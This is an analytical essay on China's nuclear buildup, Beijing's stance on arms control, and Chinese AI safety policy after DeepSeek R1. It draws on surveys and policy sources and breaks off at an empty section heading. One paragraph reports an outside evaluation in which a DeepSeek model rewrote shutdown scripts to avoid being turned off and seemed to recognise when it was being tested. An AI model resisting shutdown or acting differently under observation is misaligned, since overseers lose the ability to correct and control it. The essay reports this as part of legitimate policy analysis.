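China's nuclear arsenal nearly tripled between 2020 and 2026, and for most of that time Beijing refused American requests to discuss limits on it. This period is the closest thing to a direct test of the confidence view on the Chinese government. In November 2026 Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks with the United States and Russia, but the three leaders promised no limits. China still has only about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States, so the case is mainly evidence of how Beijing behaves while catching up.

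### How far China has come

China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, so all figures are outside estimates. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists the Pentagon's estimates as the low 200s in 2020, more than 400 in 2022, more than 500 in 2023 and more than 600 in 2024. Growth then slowed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the Pentagon reported in December 2025 that the total was still in the low 600s, after several years in which China had added about 100 warheads a year. The Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 by 2030, but it has not repeated its 2022 projection of about 1,500 by 2035.

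Hans Kristensen, Matt Korda and their colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists estimate that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the same number, but it isn't independent confirmation because Kristensen and Korda also write SIPRI's estimates. The Federation team's count of missiles and bombers reaches the Pentagon's total only if they assume that China has made up to 160 warheads for its new silos. Some past American forecasts were much too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and its 1999 forecast for 2020 was about twice what the Pentagon eventually reported. The arsenal's growth is much clearer than its exact size, since satellite images show three large new silo fields.

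Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, compare the three largest arsenals as of January 2026:

| | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Usable warheads | 620 | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| Of these, deployed with missiles or at bomber bases | about 34 | 1,770 | 1,796 |
| Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | 0 | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| Total | 620 | 5,042 | 5,420 |

China's stockpile grew between 2020 and 2026 while the American one barely changed, so the American advantage in usable warheads fell from roughly 17:1 to 6:1. The United States still has about 50 times as many deployed warheads, because China keeps most of its own in storage, away from its missiles. But China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, and the SALT negotiators counted launchers. Chinese diplomats could cite launchers to claim parity,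 but they emphasize the overall gap instead, which suggests that being behind helps them justify staying out of arms talks.

### What Beijing asks for first

Beijing has long argued that its arsenal is too far behind those of the United States and Russia for it to belong in arms talks, as The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026) notes. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's top arms control official, said that China would be happy to join the next day if the United States came down to China's level. By the Pentagon's figures, the United States would have had to give up about 3,500 usable warheads. In December 2025 a ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, urged Washington to make a "drastic and substantive cut," according to The Edge Singapore.

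On October 16, 2026, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that China's nuclear forces were nowhere near the scale of the American and Russian ones. Mao said it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage (Sputnik, *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应*, 2026).

So Beijing's argument hardly changed while the American advantage shrank by almost two-thirds. Mao's phrase for the gap literally means "not of the same order of magnitude." That was true in 2020 but is not true at the current ratio of 6 or 7 to 1, although in ordinary Chinese the phrase can also mean that two things are not comparable. The words "at this stage" leave room for Beijing to change its position later, but it has not publicly named a ratio at which it would do so.

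China's position seemed to soften slightly a month later, when Xi hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. That morning Trump told Fox News that the Chinese would agree to stop building if the United States reduced its arsenal by 2,000 weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) adds that Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China joins arms control.

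If Trump's account is accurate, Beijing now wants the United States to cut 2,000 warheads, down from about 3,500. The United States could make that cut and still have nearly three times as many usable warheads as China. The reduced demand would be the best evidence in this case for the confidence view. But Trump is the only source for it, and Xi may have dropped the old demand only for the sake of a summit.

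China's record gives some reason to doubt that it would join arms talks if its conditions were met. In 1982 Foreign Minister Huang Hua told the United Nations that China would join in disarmament once the two superpowers had stopped testing and producing nuclear weapons and had cut their arsenals by half. Washington and Moscow have since cut their arsenals by far more than half. Beijing has replaced Huang's figure with a demand for "drastic" cuts, a term it can interpret as it likes.

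### One meeting and a suspension

American and Chinese officials met in November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control. Washington was asking only for talks, the lowest level of concession. In July 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it had suspended discussions about another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

The warhead gap cannot explain the suspension, since it was no wider than when Beijing agreed to the first meeting. Beijing would withhold talks as a punishment only if it thought Washington wanted them more than Beijing did. This habit is older than the buildup, as Beijing also suspended military exchanges over Taiwan arms sales in 2008 and 2010, when its arsenal was about a third of its present size. The suspension therefore gives less support than it seems to for the expectations view, in which a stronger China has less need of American goodwill. It also did not rule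 out every nuclear agreement, because four months later Xi joined Biden in the statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It was China's third white paper on arms control, after those of 1995 and 2005, and the first since the nuclear buildup became public, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*. Beijing repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that Beijing gave only a limited explanation of why it was building so many more of them. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought detailed transparency had never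 been likely.

Chinese officials still describe the arsenal as the minimum that national security requires. They applied that standard to about 200 warheads in 2020 and apply it to about 620 now, so it sets no visible limit on the force. Other official language has become more ambitious. *Chinese Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) contrasts the older description of a "lean and effective" force with the "high-level" strategic deterrent system that officials began to describe in 2021.

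China has generally not become more open as its nuclear force has grown, which suggests that strength has not made disclosure safer. It has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017, and it has barely acknowledged its new silo fields. Kristensen and colleagues record one surprising exception. In September 2024, two months after suspending the talks, China notified the United States and France before test-launching an intercontinental missile. Such a notification reveals almost nothing about the arsenal but reduces the chance that someone will mistake a test for an attack.

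### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The same month an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test in June 2020. China's ambassador called the accusation groundless. Some talks took place despite the dispute. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes quiet American discussions with China about its arsenal and the alleged test, and an October meeting of the five nuclear powers that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognizes.

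CNN reported that China had proposed that the two countries visit each other's weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied making the offer. It would have been a surprising one from a government that refuses to say how many warheads it has.

The summit on November 19 produced a short declaration. In Xinhua's text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three countries say they will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration sets no limits and no date for discussing them. Russia was also an obstacle. The next day its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the conditions for formal disarmament talks did not yet exist, according to *Рябков* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Ведомости.

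Still, this was a change from December 2025, when a draft Pentagon report seen by Reuters found that Beijing had "no appetite" for arms control talks (Taipei Times, 2025). Extra warheads are unlikely to be the reason, since SIPRI estimates that China added only about 20 during 2025. The larger changes were that relations between Trump and Xi were calmer and that the Shenzhen declaration asked Beijing to discuss risks, whereas Mao had been answering a question about disarmament.

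The setting may also have helped. Xi was the host, and he described China, Russia and the United States as the main victors of the Second World War. This fits the confidence view, but the appearance of equality came from the guest list and a shared history, neither of which required 620 warheads.

### What the buildup is for

Tong Zhao's Carnegie study of the politics behind the buildup came out in July 2024, on the day Beijing announced the suspension of arms talks. Zhao traces the buildup to Chinese leaders' belief that Washington is hostile because it has not accepted China's rise. They expect a larger arsenal to convince Americans that they cannot contain China by force and must settle for coexistence. Chinese officials want the two countries to stabilize their political relationship before they take up nuclear issues, and on this theory the arsenal helps to stabilize it.

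In a later talk, *Political drivers of China's nuclear buildup*, Zhao (2024) attributes the expansion partly to changes in how China's leadership makes decisions, which foreign analysts do not yet understand well. This matters for the confidence view. If a general had calculated that China needed 900 warheads to survive an American attack, the buildup would have a clear end point, and Beijing might then be ready to talk. A leader who wants an arsenal large enough to change American attitudes has no such number to aim for.

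The threshold for talks can therefore keep moving. Suppose China reaches 1,000 warheads and Washington responds by putting more of its stored warheads on missiles, as some Americans already propose. Chinese leaders could conclude either that their theory was wrong or that 1,000 was too few, and they couldn't determine which from the theory itself. American missile defense might also raise the threshold. The more incoming missiles Trump's planned Golden Dome system could stop, the more China would need. The system would cost an estimated $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

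Hui Zhang, another specialist on Chinese nuclear weapons, gives an explanation that implies a clearer limit to the buildup. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources that the size of the force has depended on which country China's leaders considered their main adversary. In the 1980s they built against the Soviet Union and came to regard the result as sufficient. In Zhang's account, the main adversary is now the United States, which is harder to deter, so China needs more weapons to have a sufficient force but does not need parity.

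Some of the physical evidence supports Zhang's view over that of American officials who think China is racing to parity. China has had the technology to put several warheads on one missile since the early 1980s, but did not deploy it until 2014 and apparently has not used it in the new silo fields. The slower production since 2024 is also consistent with Zhang's view, although it may have causes unrelated to strategy.

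The two accounts will be easier to tell apart later. Zhang will look right if the arsenal levels off well below the American one and Beijing then accepts limits, and Zhao will look right if the arsenal keeps growing and Beijing still calls talks premature. Both accounts imply that China wants more strength before it negotiates and that American pressure for early talks will probably fail, but they differ on whether waiting would work.

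### Catching up and having caught up

Supporters of the confidence view can object that this case doesn't count against it because China has not reached parity. They never claimed that resistance would decline steadily, and they can argue that a country resists until it is close to equal and then changes its mind fairly suddenly. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the current expansion will lead to parity, and even 1,500 warheads in 2035 would be less than half the present American stockpile.

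The objection is a good one. China's nuclear arsenal is now about as large relative to America's as the Soviet Union's was in 1963, when Moscow accepted a hotline and a test ban but refused inspectors. China has likewise agreed to discuss risks but refused limits. Someone who knew the Soviet record could have predicted this without knowing how Beijing would behave as Washington's equal.

The case still counts somewhat against the confidence view, though, because that view rests partly on fears that should fade before China reaches parity, such as the fear that an enemy who knew where the weapons were could destroy them. China has built hundreds of silos, put missiles on submarines, and developed satellites that can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds. Its force must be much harder to destroy than it was in 2020. Yet Beijing is hardly more open about the arsenal, which suggests either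 that it does not feel much safer or that vulnerability was never the main reason for secrecy.

The strongest part of the view is that China resists limits that would lock in its disadvantage. France has urged the five nuclear powers to discuss a moratorium on producing material for nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues cite estimates that China's existing stock is enough for about 1,000 warheads, so a moratorium would hold China near a quarter of the American total. Beijing's reluctance to accept this would be unsurprising even if its leaders had no hope of overtaking anyone. Offering a freeze when both countries had 3,000 warheads would properly test this explanation, but China would not reach that number until about 2050 even if it went back to adding about 100 warheads a year.

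AI may provide an earlier test of whether Beijing will accept limits once it is close to the United States. Chinese models trail American ones by months, so Beijing would find it hard to refuse limits on AI by arguing, as it does about nuclear weapons, that its capabilities are of a different order of magnitude.

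## DeepSeek: how Chinese AI policy changed after January 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to persuade Chinese leaders that their country had nearly caught up with the United States. Beijing has since issued many more AI safety rules, but these are weaker evidence for the confidence view than they appear. Officials and companies had prepared several of the measures before R1 was released. Almost all of them concern Chinese companies' obligations to the Chinese state, and they include no commitments to the United States.

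### A cheap model near the frontier

R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, an approach OpenAI had introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. The two models scored about equally well on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone could download and run it. China was still behind, because OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes o1 as significantly less powerful than o3.

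The cost surprised people as much as the performance. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. That figure excluded salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, but it was still far below what people thought American companies were spending. DeepSeek did this despite American export controls. On January 27, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

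R1's success seems to have surprised Chinese leaders too, according to a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper. Premier Li Qiang asked DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the government's draft annual work report. Xi also met Liang (Singer, Elmgren and Guest 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). While the public celebrated, local governments and state-owned companies rushed to use DeepSeek's models. Doctors used them to help with treatment plans, and officials to look for missing people.

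### The Carnegie cycle

The Carnegie Endowment paper places this reaction in a longer cycle. China's leaders loosen the rules and use technology to promote growth when they feel technologically vulnerable, and tighten control, often for ideological reasons, when they feel strong. Fast economic growth also makes it easier for the government to accept harm to its technology companies. Until 2025 technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, so Beijing's choices were fairly predictable.

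China's leaders thought the country was behind in AI in 2017, when the government published a plan to make it a global leader by 2030. Until early 2020, the government spent heavily and set few rules. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, when the American share was 38 percent. The Cyberspace Administration, which polices online content, had only a marginal role. Toward the end of the period, party officials began to worry about deepfakes and about algorithms that chose people's news.

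Between 2020 and late 2022, many in the party believed that China had caught up or even moved ahead in important areas of AI. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021. The government blocked the financial company Ant Group's share listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. The Cyberspace Administration became the main AI regulator. Its March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms created a compulsory register of algorithms and led platforms to let users turn recommendations off. Another set, in January 2023, required labels on deepfakes. Some provisions, such as a duty to spread "positive energy," were too vague to enforce.

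ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that confidence, a month after Washington restricted chip exports. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese commentators asking why the breakthrough had not happened in China, five years after the national plan. Economic growth also fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent the following June.

At first the Cyberspace Administration carried on as before. Its draft rules for generative AI, published in April 2023, would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and output were true, accurate, objective and diverse, which is effectively impossible. Scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softer wording, and Baidu, which had recently released a chatbot to invited users, lobbied quietly. The final rules, issued in July 2023, included many of the scholars' suggestions. They called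 for companies to take effective measures to improve their training data and exempted models not offered to the public. The state planning commission, whose main concern is growth, signed the rules directly after the Cyberspace Administration. The government also put off a general AI law. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

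The fourth period in the Carnegie Endowment paper begins with the release of DeepSeek's R1. Technological confidence returned, and in March 2025 regulators adopted rules requiring both visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. But the economy was still weak, and venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by almost half in a year. Technological confidence and economic growth had diverged for the first time since 2017, so the paper left open whether a second crackdown would follow.

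The best evidence for the cycle is the revision of 2023, when the same regulator softened the same text within three months. But either fear of falling behind or fear of a recession could explain that change. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 also has other explanations, including Xi's campaign against inequality and the party's hundredth anniversary. In those years the government also wrecked the private tutoring industry, which was not part of a technological race. Regulators rarely write rules for a technology before it is in wide use, so some tightening would probably have come after 2017 whatever the leaders felt.

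### Safety measures before and after R1

In December 2024, a month before R1, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments. They promised to use red teams to look for severe threats and be open about what their models could and could not do. The text closely resembles the commitments that companies from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May, where Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign. But the companies at Seoul also promised to set danger thresholds and plan what they would do if a model crossed one. Singer thinks the Chinese text may lack such thresholds because Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI after the earlier crackdown.

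These promises are voluntary but have some official weight, because a think tank under the industry ministry announced them. The same think tank led industry working groups in 2019 and 2020 whose recommendations became a basis for the rules on algorithms and deepfakes. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) questions the apparent agreement with Western companies, because the party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and officials often use it to include control of information.

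The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. It calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing institutions, centered on Tsinghua University, whose main job is to represent China abroad. The association does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Scientists in China had begun raising concerns about advanced AI in the late 2010s. After Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a group with good government connections worked toward such a body. R1 appeared only weeks before the launch, too late to be the reason for it. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed the association mostly to gain a voice in global discussions.

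At a Politburo study session on April 25, 2025, the first on AI since 2018, Xi warned that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi also stressed the importance of achieving superiority in AI and improving Chinese chips, so he may take the risks seriously and still want China to lead.

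Many of the measures adopted since R1 were already in progress when it came out:

| Measure | Date | Under way before R1? | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety commitments | December 2024, updated July 2025 | Yes | No |
| CnAISDA | February 2025 | Yes, after years of preparation | No |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Adopted March 2025, in force September 2025 | Yes, draft of September 2024 | Yes |
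| Emergency response guidelines for generative AI | September 2025 | Yes, draft of December 2024 | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2025 and September 2026 | Yes, first version of September 2024 | No |
| Rules on AI companions | 2026 | No | Yes |
| Export controls on AI technology | Draft of October 2026 | No | Not yet |

R1 may have sped up some of the older projects or changed their content. For instance, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the July 2025 update to the commitments, companies promised to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields," and five more companies signed. But Beijing had taken up AI safety before R1 came out, so confidence gained from R1 can't be why it started.

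The newer measures are also mixed, and they do not look much like the crackdown of 2020 to 2022. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds that an October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which mentions AI risks, created no new duties for developers. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the 2026 rules on companion chatbots ban virtual partners for minors, but that regulators dropped requirements companies would have found hard to meet at scale. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that prefers guidance to new binding law.

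Official guidance now takes catastrophic risks more seriously than it used to. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, warns that AI has begun to improve itself and may develop faster than people can foresee or control. It also calls innovation the first priority. TC260's new AI safety working group met for the first time in March 2026. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, wanted to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognize each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Daily practice has changed less. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that regulators still concentrated on content and information security, and that leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as a compliance matter.

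### Export controls as a safety measure

The closest match to Carnegie's prediction came on October 16, 2026, when two ministries proposed restricting or banning exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the restrictions could cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. The proposal would ban exports of AI agents designed for national defense. It does not cover foreign customers' use of Chinese models through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

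The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Parts of the draft would do that. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) notes that it would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware, which would make Americans safer too. But a limit on exporting the largest models also keeps valuable know-how away from competitors. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that China used to rely on imported technology but now exports its own, so it has to stop core technologies from leaking out, an explanation that fits the cycle well.

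By early July, when officials were already discussing the restrictions with companies, China had reasons for both confidence and worry. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) also reports that a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, was by then almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. But in June Washington had blocked foreigners from using the latest version of Mythos, and Stan's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes private fear in China of a powerful model it could not obtain. Under Carnegie's cycle, leaders who felt newly vulnerable should have loosened the rules. Instead they tightened the rules, either because they felt strong despite Mythos or because the danger mattered more to them than their position in the race.

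### Secrecy, rapid adoption and few published tests

Beijing's closer control of AI has not always helped safety. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, some DeepSeek employees had reportedly handed in their passports by July 2025 because they knew things that might count as state secrets. The authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek is based, reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters not to approach its staff. In the July 2026 talks, officials considered treating leaks of AI technology as an offense under the National Security Law.

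These measures protect secrets, but they make foreign cooperation harder, even if Chinese leaders worry about the same risks as Americans do. Joint testing is difficult if Chinese specialists need permission to attend meetings, and a researcher who discusses a model's weaknesses with foreigners might be accused of revealing secrets.

The government has meanwhile promoted the use of AI across the economy through a campaign called AI+. The campaign began at a conference on economic policy in December 2024, also before R1's release. The Carnegie Endowment paper compared it to a rallying cry in mid-2025 because it had no detailed plan, but local officials were already setting targets. Liaoning province wanted an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. In August 2025 the State Council issued a national plan with a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and new kinds of smart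 devices by 2027. A government with such targets has a strong reason to avoid safety rules that delay new models.

Chinese developers also publish little about their safety tests. Concordia AI, a research group that specializes in AI safety in China, found that five of the ten leading developers had reported safety results with at least one release over the past year, according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis used a stricter measure, counting individual models. It found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, or 3.6 percent. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) adds that only nine models had results published at or before launch. The total includes years when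 few companies anywhere published such tests, and some companies may have tested in private.

Some AI companies outside China also have poor safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Two Chinese companies have also become more careful recently. One of them, Moonshot, said in October 2026 that it had removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it did not want to publish weights that advanced the frontier of cyber capability.

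DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), and had no say over the findings, some of which were unflattering. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40 percent of the relevant tests without added safeguards and 12 percent with them. Concordia AI advises caution about both figures because the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested. A company that publishes results like these has less to hide from foreign testers, but this was DeepSeek's own decision and does not commit Beijing to anything.

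### From rules at home to concessions abroad

Beijing gives up much less by adopting a domestic rule than by making the same promise to Washington. Regulators can soften the rule when the economy weakens, as they did in 2023, and no foreigner needs to inspect a data center to check compliance. A domestic rule also doesn't expose Xi to the charge of giving in to Washington. Domestic regulation therefore raises none of the fears behind the confidence view.

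Carnegie's cycle may even imply more resistance abroad. If leaders tighten the rules when they feel strong because they want control over a powerful technology, the same wish should make them reluctant to share that control with a rival. The two can be seen side by side in September 2026. Framework 3.0 warned about self-improving AI, which is also one of the main worries of Americans who want a slowdown. In the same month the Foreign Ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering," as Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

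Chinese commentators have given a reason for treating the two so differently. Thorbecke cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology. In July 2026 Xi called for AI to stay under human control but opposed stretching the concept of national security too far. A success like R1 does little to remove this suspicion, and could strengthen it if Chinese officials think Washington has more reason to contain a successful rival.

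Confidence has also encouraged Beijing to build its own institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed on as founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. The organization's stated aim is to help developing countries catch up in AI. China may accept some rules more readily in a body it helped create, but joining such a body is not a safety concession to the United States.

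Still, domestic regulation could make some concessions easier. Chinese rules already require companies to report incidents, and a government has to hear of an AI accident before it can warn another government. Zhang and colleagues see Chinese, European and US state rules converging, and recommend that Beijing require developers to set danger thresholds and decide in advance what to do when a model crosses one. If Chinese companies already had to do this at home, a matching promise to Washington would require little more of them. Domestic rules would help most with incident channels and shared testing, but none so far prepares for foreign inspectors or a cap on training runs.

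Beijing's dealings with foreign governments did not clearly change in January 2025. Before then, while its leaders still thought China was behind, it signed the Bletchley declaration on AI risks, held one round of talks with American officials in Geneva, and agreed to the statement on human control of nuclear weapons. A few weeks after R1, it signed the closing statement of the Paris summit, which the United States refused to sign. Beijing had little to accept or refuse for the rest of 2025, because the Trump administration was more interested in AI's opportunities than in its risks. The year after R1 is therefore a poor test of either view, even though Chinese confidence rose sharply.

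The Carnegie Endowment paper expected Beijing to impose more controls if growth recovered, so mild regulation since R1 may reflect the weak economy more than a lack of confidence. The weak economy could also affect which concessions Beijing makes to other governments. A government counting on AI to revive growth would lose more by agreeing to slow AI development than one with a booming economy, however close its models were to the American ones, but it would lose almost nothing by agreeing to report accidents.

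## Public expectations of overtaking the United States

The expectations view holds that successes such as DeepSeek's R1 have led Chinese people to expect victory over the United States in AI, and that this expectation makes it harder for their leaders to compromise. Surveys find great confidence that China will grow stronger, but no published survey appears to have asked Chinese people whether their country will overtake the United States in AI, or whether they would accept an agreement that ruled this out. Experiments on military crises suggest that Chinese leaders can make a concession more popular by explaining it well, but that a concession is less popular when made in response to American threats.

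### Celebration and caution after DeepSeek

At Lunar New Year in 2025, crowds visited the Guangdong village where DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, grew up. Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app* describes the banners welcoming Liang home. It also reports that Hu Xijin, the nationalist former editor of Global Times, saw DeepSeek's success as evidence that American sanctions had "failed to block China's progress." Nover's *How DeepSeek changed China's AI ambitions* quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who told reporters that March, "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough." In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, the host recalls that Feng Ji, creator of the video game Black Myth: Wukong, went further and spoke of DeepSeek as shaping China's national destiny.

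Hu and Wang claimed that China could withstand American pressure, which is more modest than claiming it would win. Someone who believes that sanctions have failed will see less reason to make concessions to get them lifted, but may still expect the United States to stay ahead. Chinese state media left out that DeepSeek had relied mainly on Nvidia chips. Liang acknowledged that limited access to advanced chips could hold the company back. People who heard only that DeepSeek had beaten the sanctions could easily overestimate how close China was to the lead.

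Other Chinese commentators emphasized cooperation with the United States. In *DeepSeek success shouldn't be seen as a win for China*, Wong argued that DeepSeek's success was neither a win for China nor a loss for the United States, and that it showed how much the two countries' scientists could gain from working together. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called in April 2025 for the two countries to build trust and address existential risks from AI, according to MIRI. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) warned that governments that discussed AI only as a rivalry might miss one of their few chances to cooperate. Wong and Xiao are academics and published these two articles in English, so they probably reached far fewer people in China than Hu did.

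### The goal for 2030

The Chinese government aimed to lead in AI long before R1. Its 2017 plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and make major breakthroughs by 2025. It also called for China to reach a world-leading level in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, and to become the world's main center of AI innovation by then.

The plan sets a deadline against which the public can judge the government. But it does not define a world-leading level or commit China to overtaking the United States. Beijing could declare success in 2030 because the world used Chinese open models or because Chinese factories used the most AI, even if an American company still had the most capable model.

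Because the goal is flexible, a cap on the largest training runs would conflict with it only if people took leadership to mean having the best frontier model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Beijing's most specific targets concern adoption, and companies could meet most of them with models well below the cap.

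### What surveys say about China's rise

Several recent surveys cover national power and relations with the United States. CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Xiao's center at Tsinghua, is the third in an annual series of online surveys. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* describes a survey that the Council ran with the Carter Center, another American organization. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump is making China great again* covers 21 countries, including China. A fourth survey, in the Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade with United States*, focuses on the trade war.

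| Survey | Dates | Sample | Main findings in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs | April to June 2025 | 1,002 | 95% expect China to grow at least somewhat stronger in five years; 48% want it to share world leadership, 41% want it to dominate |
| CISS | July and September 2025 | 2,000 | Over 80% say China's influence has risen in five years; over half expect American influence to fall in the next ten |
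| European Council on Foreign Relations | November 2025 | 25,949 in all 21 countries | About 25% expect American influence to fall in the next ten years; 61% see the United States as a threat |
| The Carter Center | October 2025 to January 2026 | 2,506 | 57% expect a balanced trade deal, 29% expect large American concessions and 5% expect large Chinese ones |

Almost everyone expects China to rise, but far fewer people expect or want it to dominate. The preference for shared leadership counts against the expectations view, because people who want China to be one of two leaders would lose little from an agreement that kept the countries level. The 41 percent who want dominance would lose more, and there are enough of them to worry a government that fears nationalist criticism.

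The CISS and European figures on American decline differ by a factor of two, although the surveys took place within months of each other and asked about the same ten years. Sampling and wording probably explain much of the difference. Given this gap, no single percentage should be treated as the Chinese public's settled view.

The surveys also provide no evidence that R1 caused this optimism. The CISS survey of 2024, the year before R1's release, had already found people optimistic about China's future status. In the 2025 survey, young people had their highest hopes for military strength and technological innovation, but only 8 percent of all respondents chose technological competition as the most important factor in relations with the United States, compared with 52 percent who chose economic and trade interests.

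Pollsters have asked people in other countries who leads in AI, but they have not asked people in China. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults whether the United States or China was more advanced. Another 2026 poll, by the company Public First, found that the view that China leads is widespread in both rich and emerging economies, according to The Next Web. But Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* notes that Public First did not poll in China. The only evidence that Chinese people expect to win the AI race is therefore general optimism about China and the enthusiasm of some commentators.

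### What they say about slowing AI

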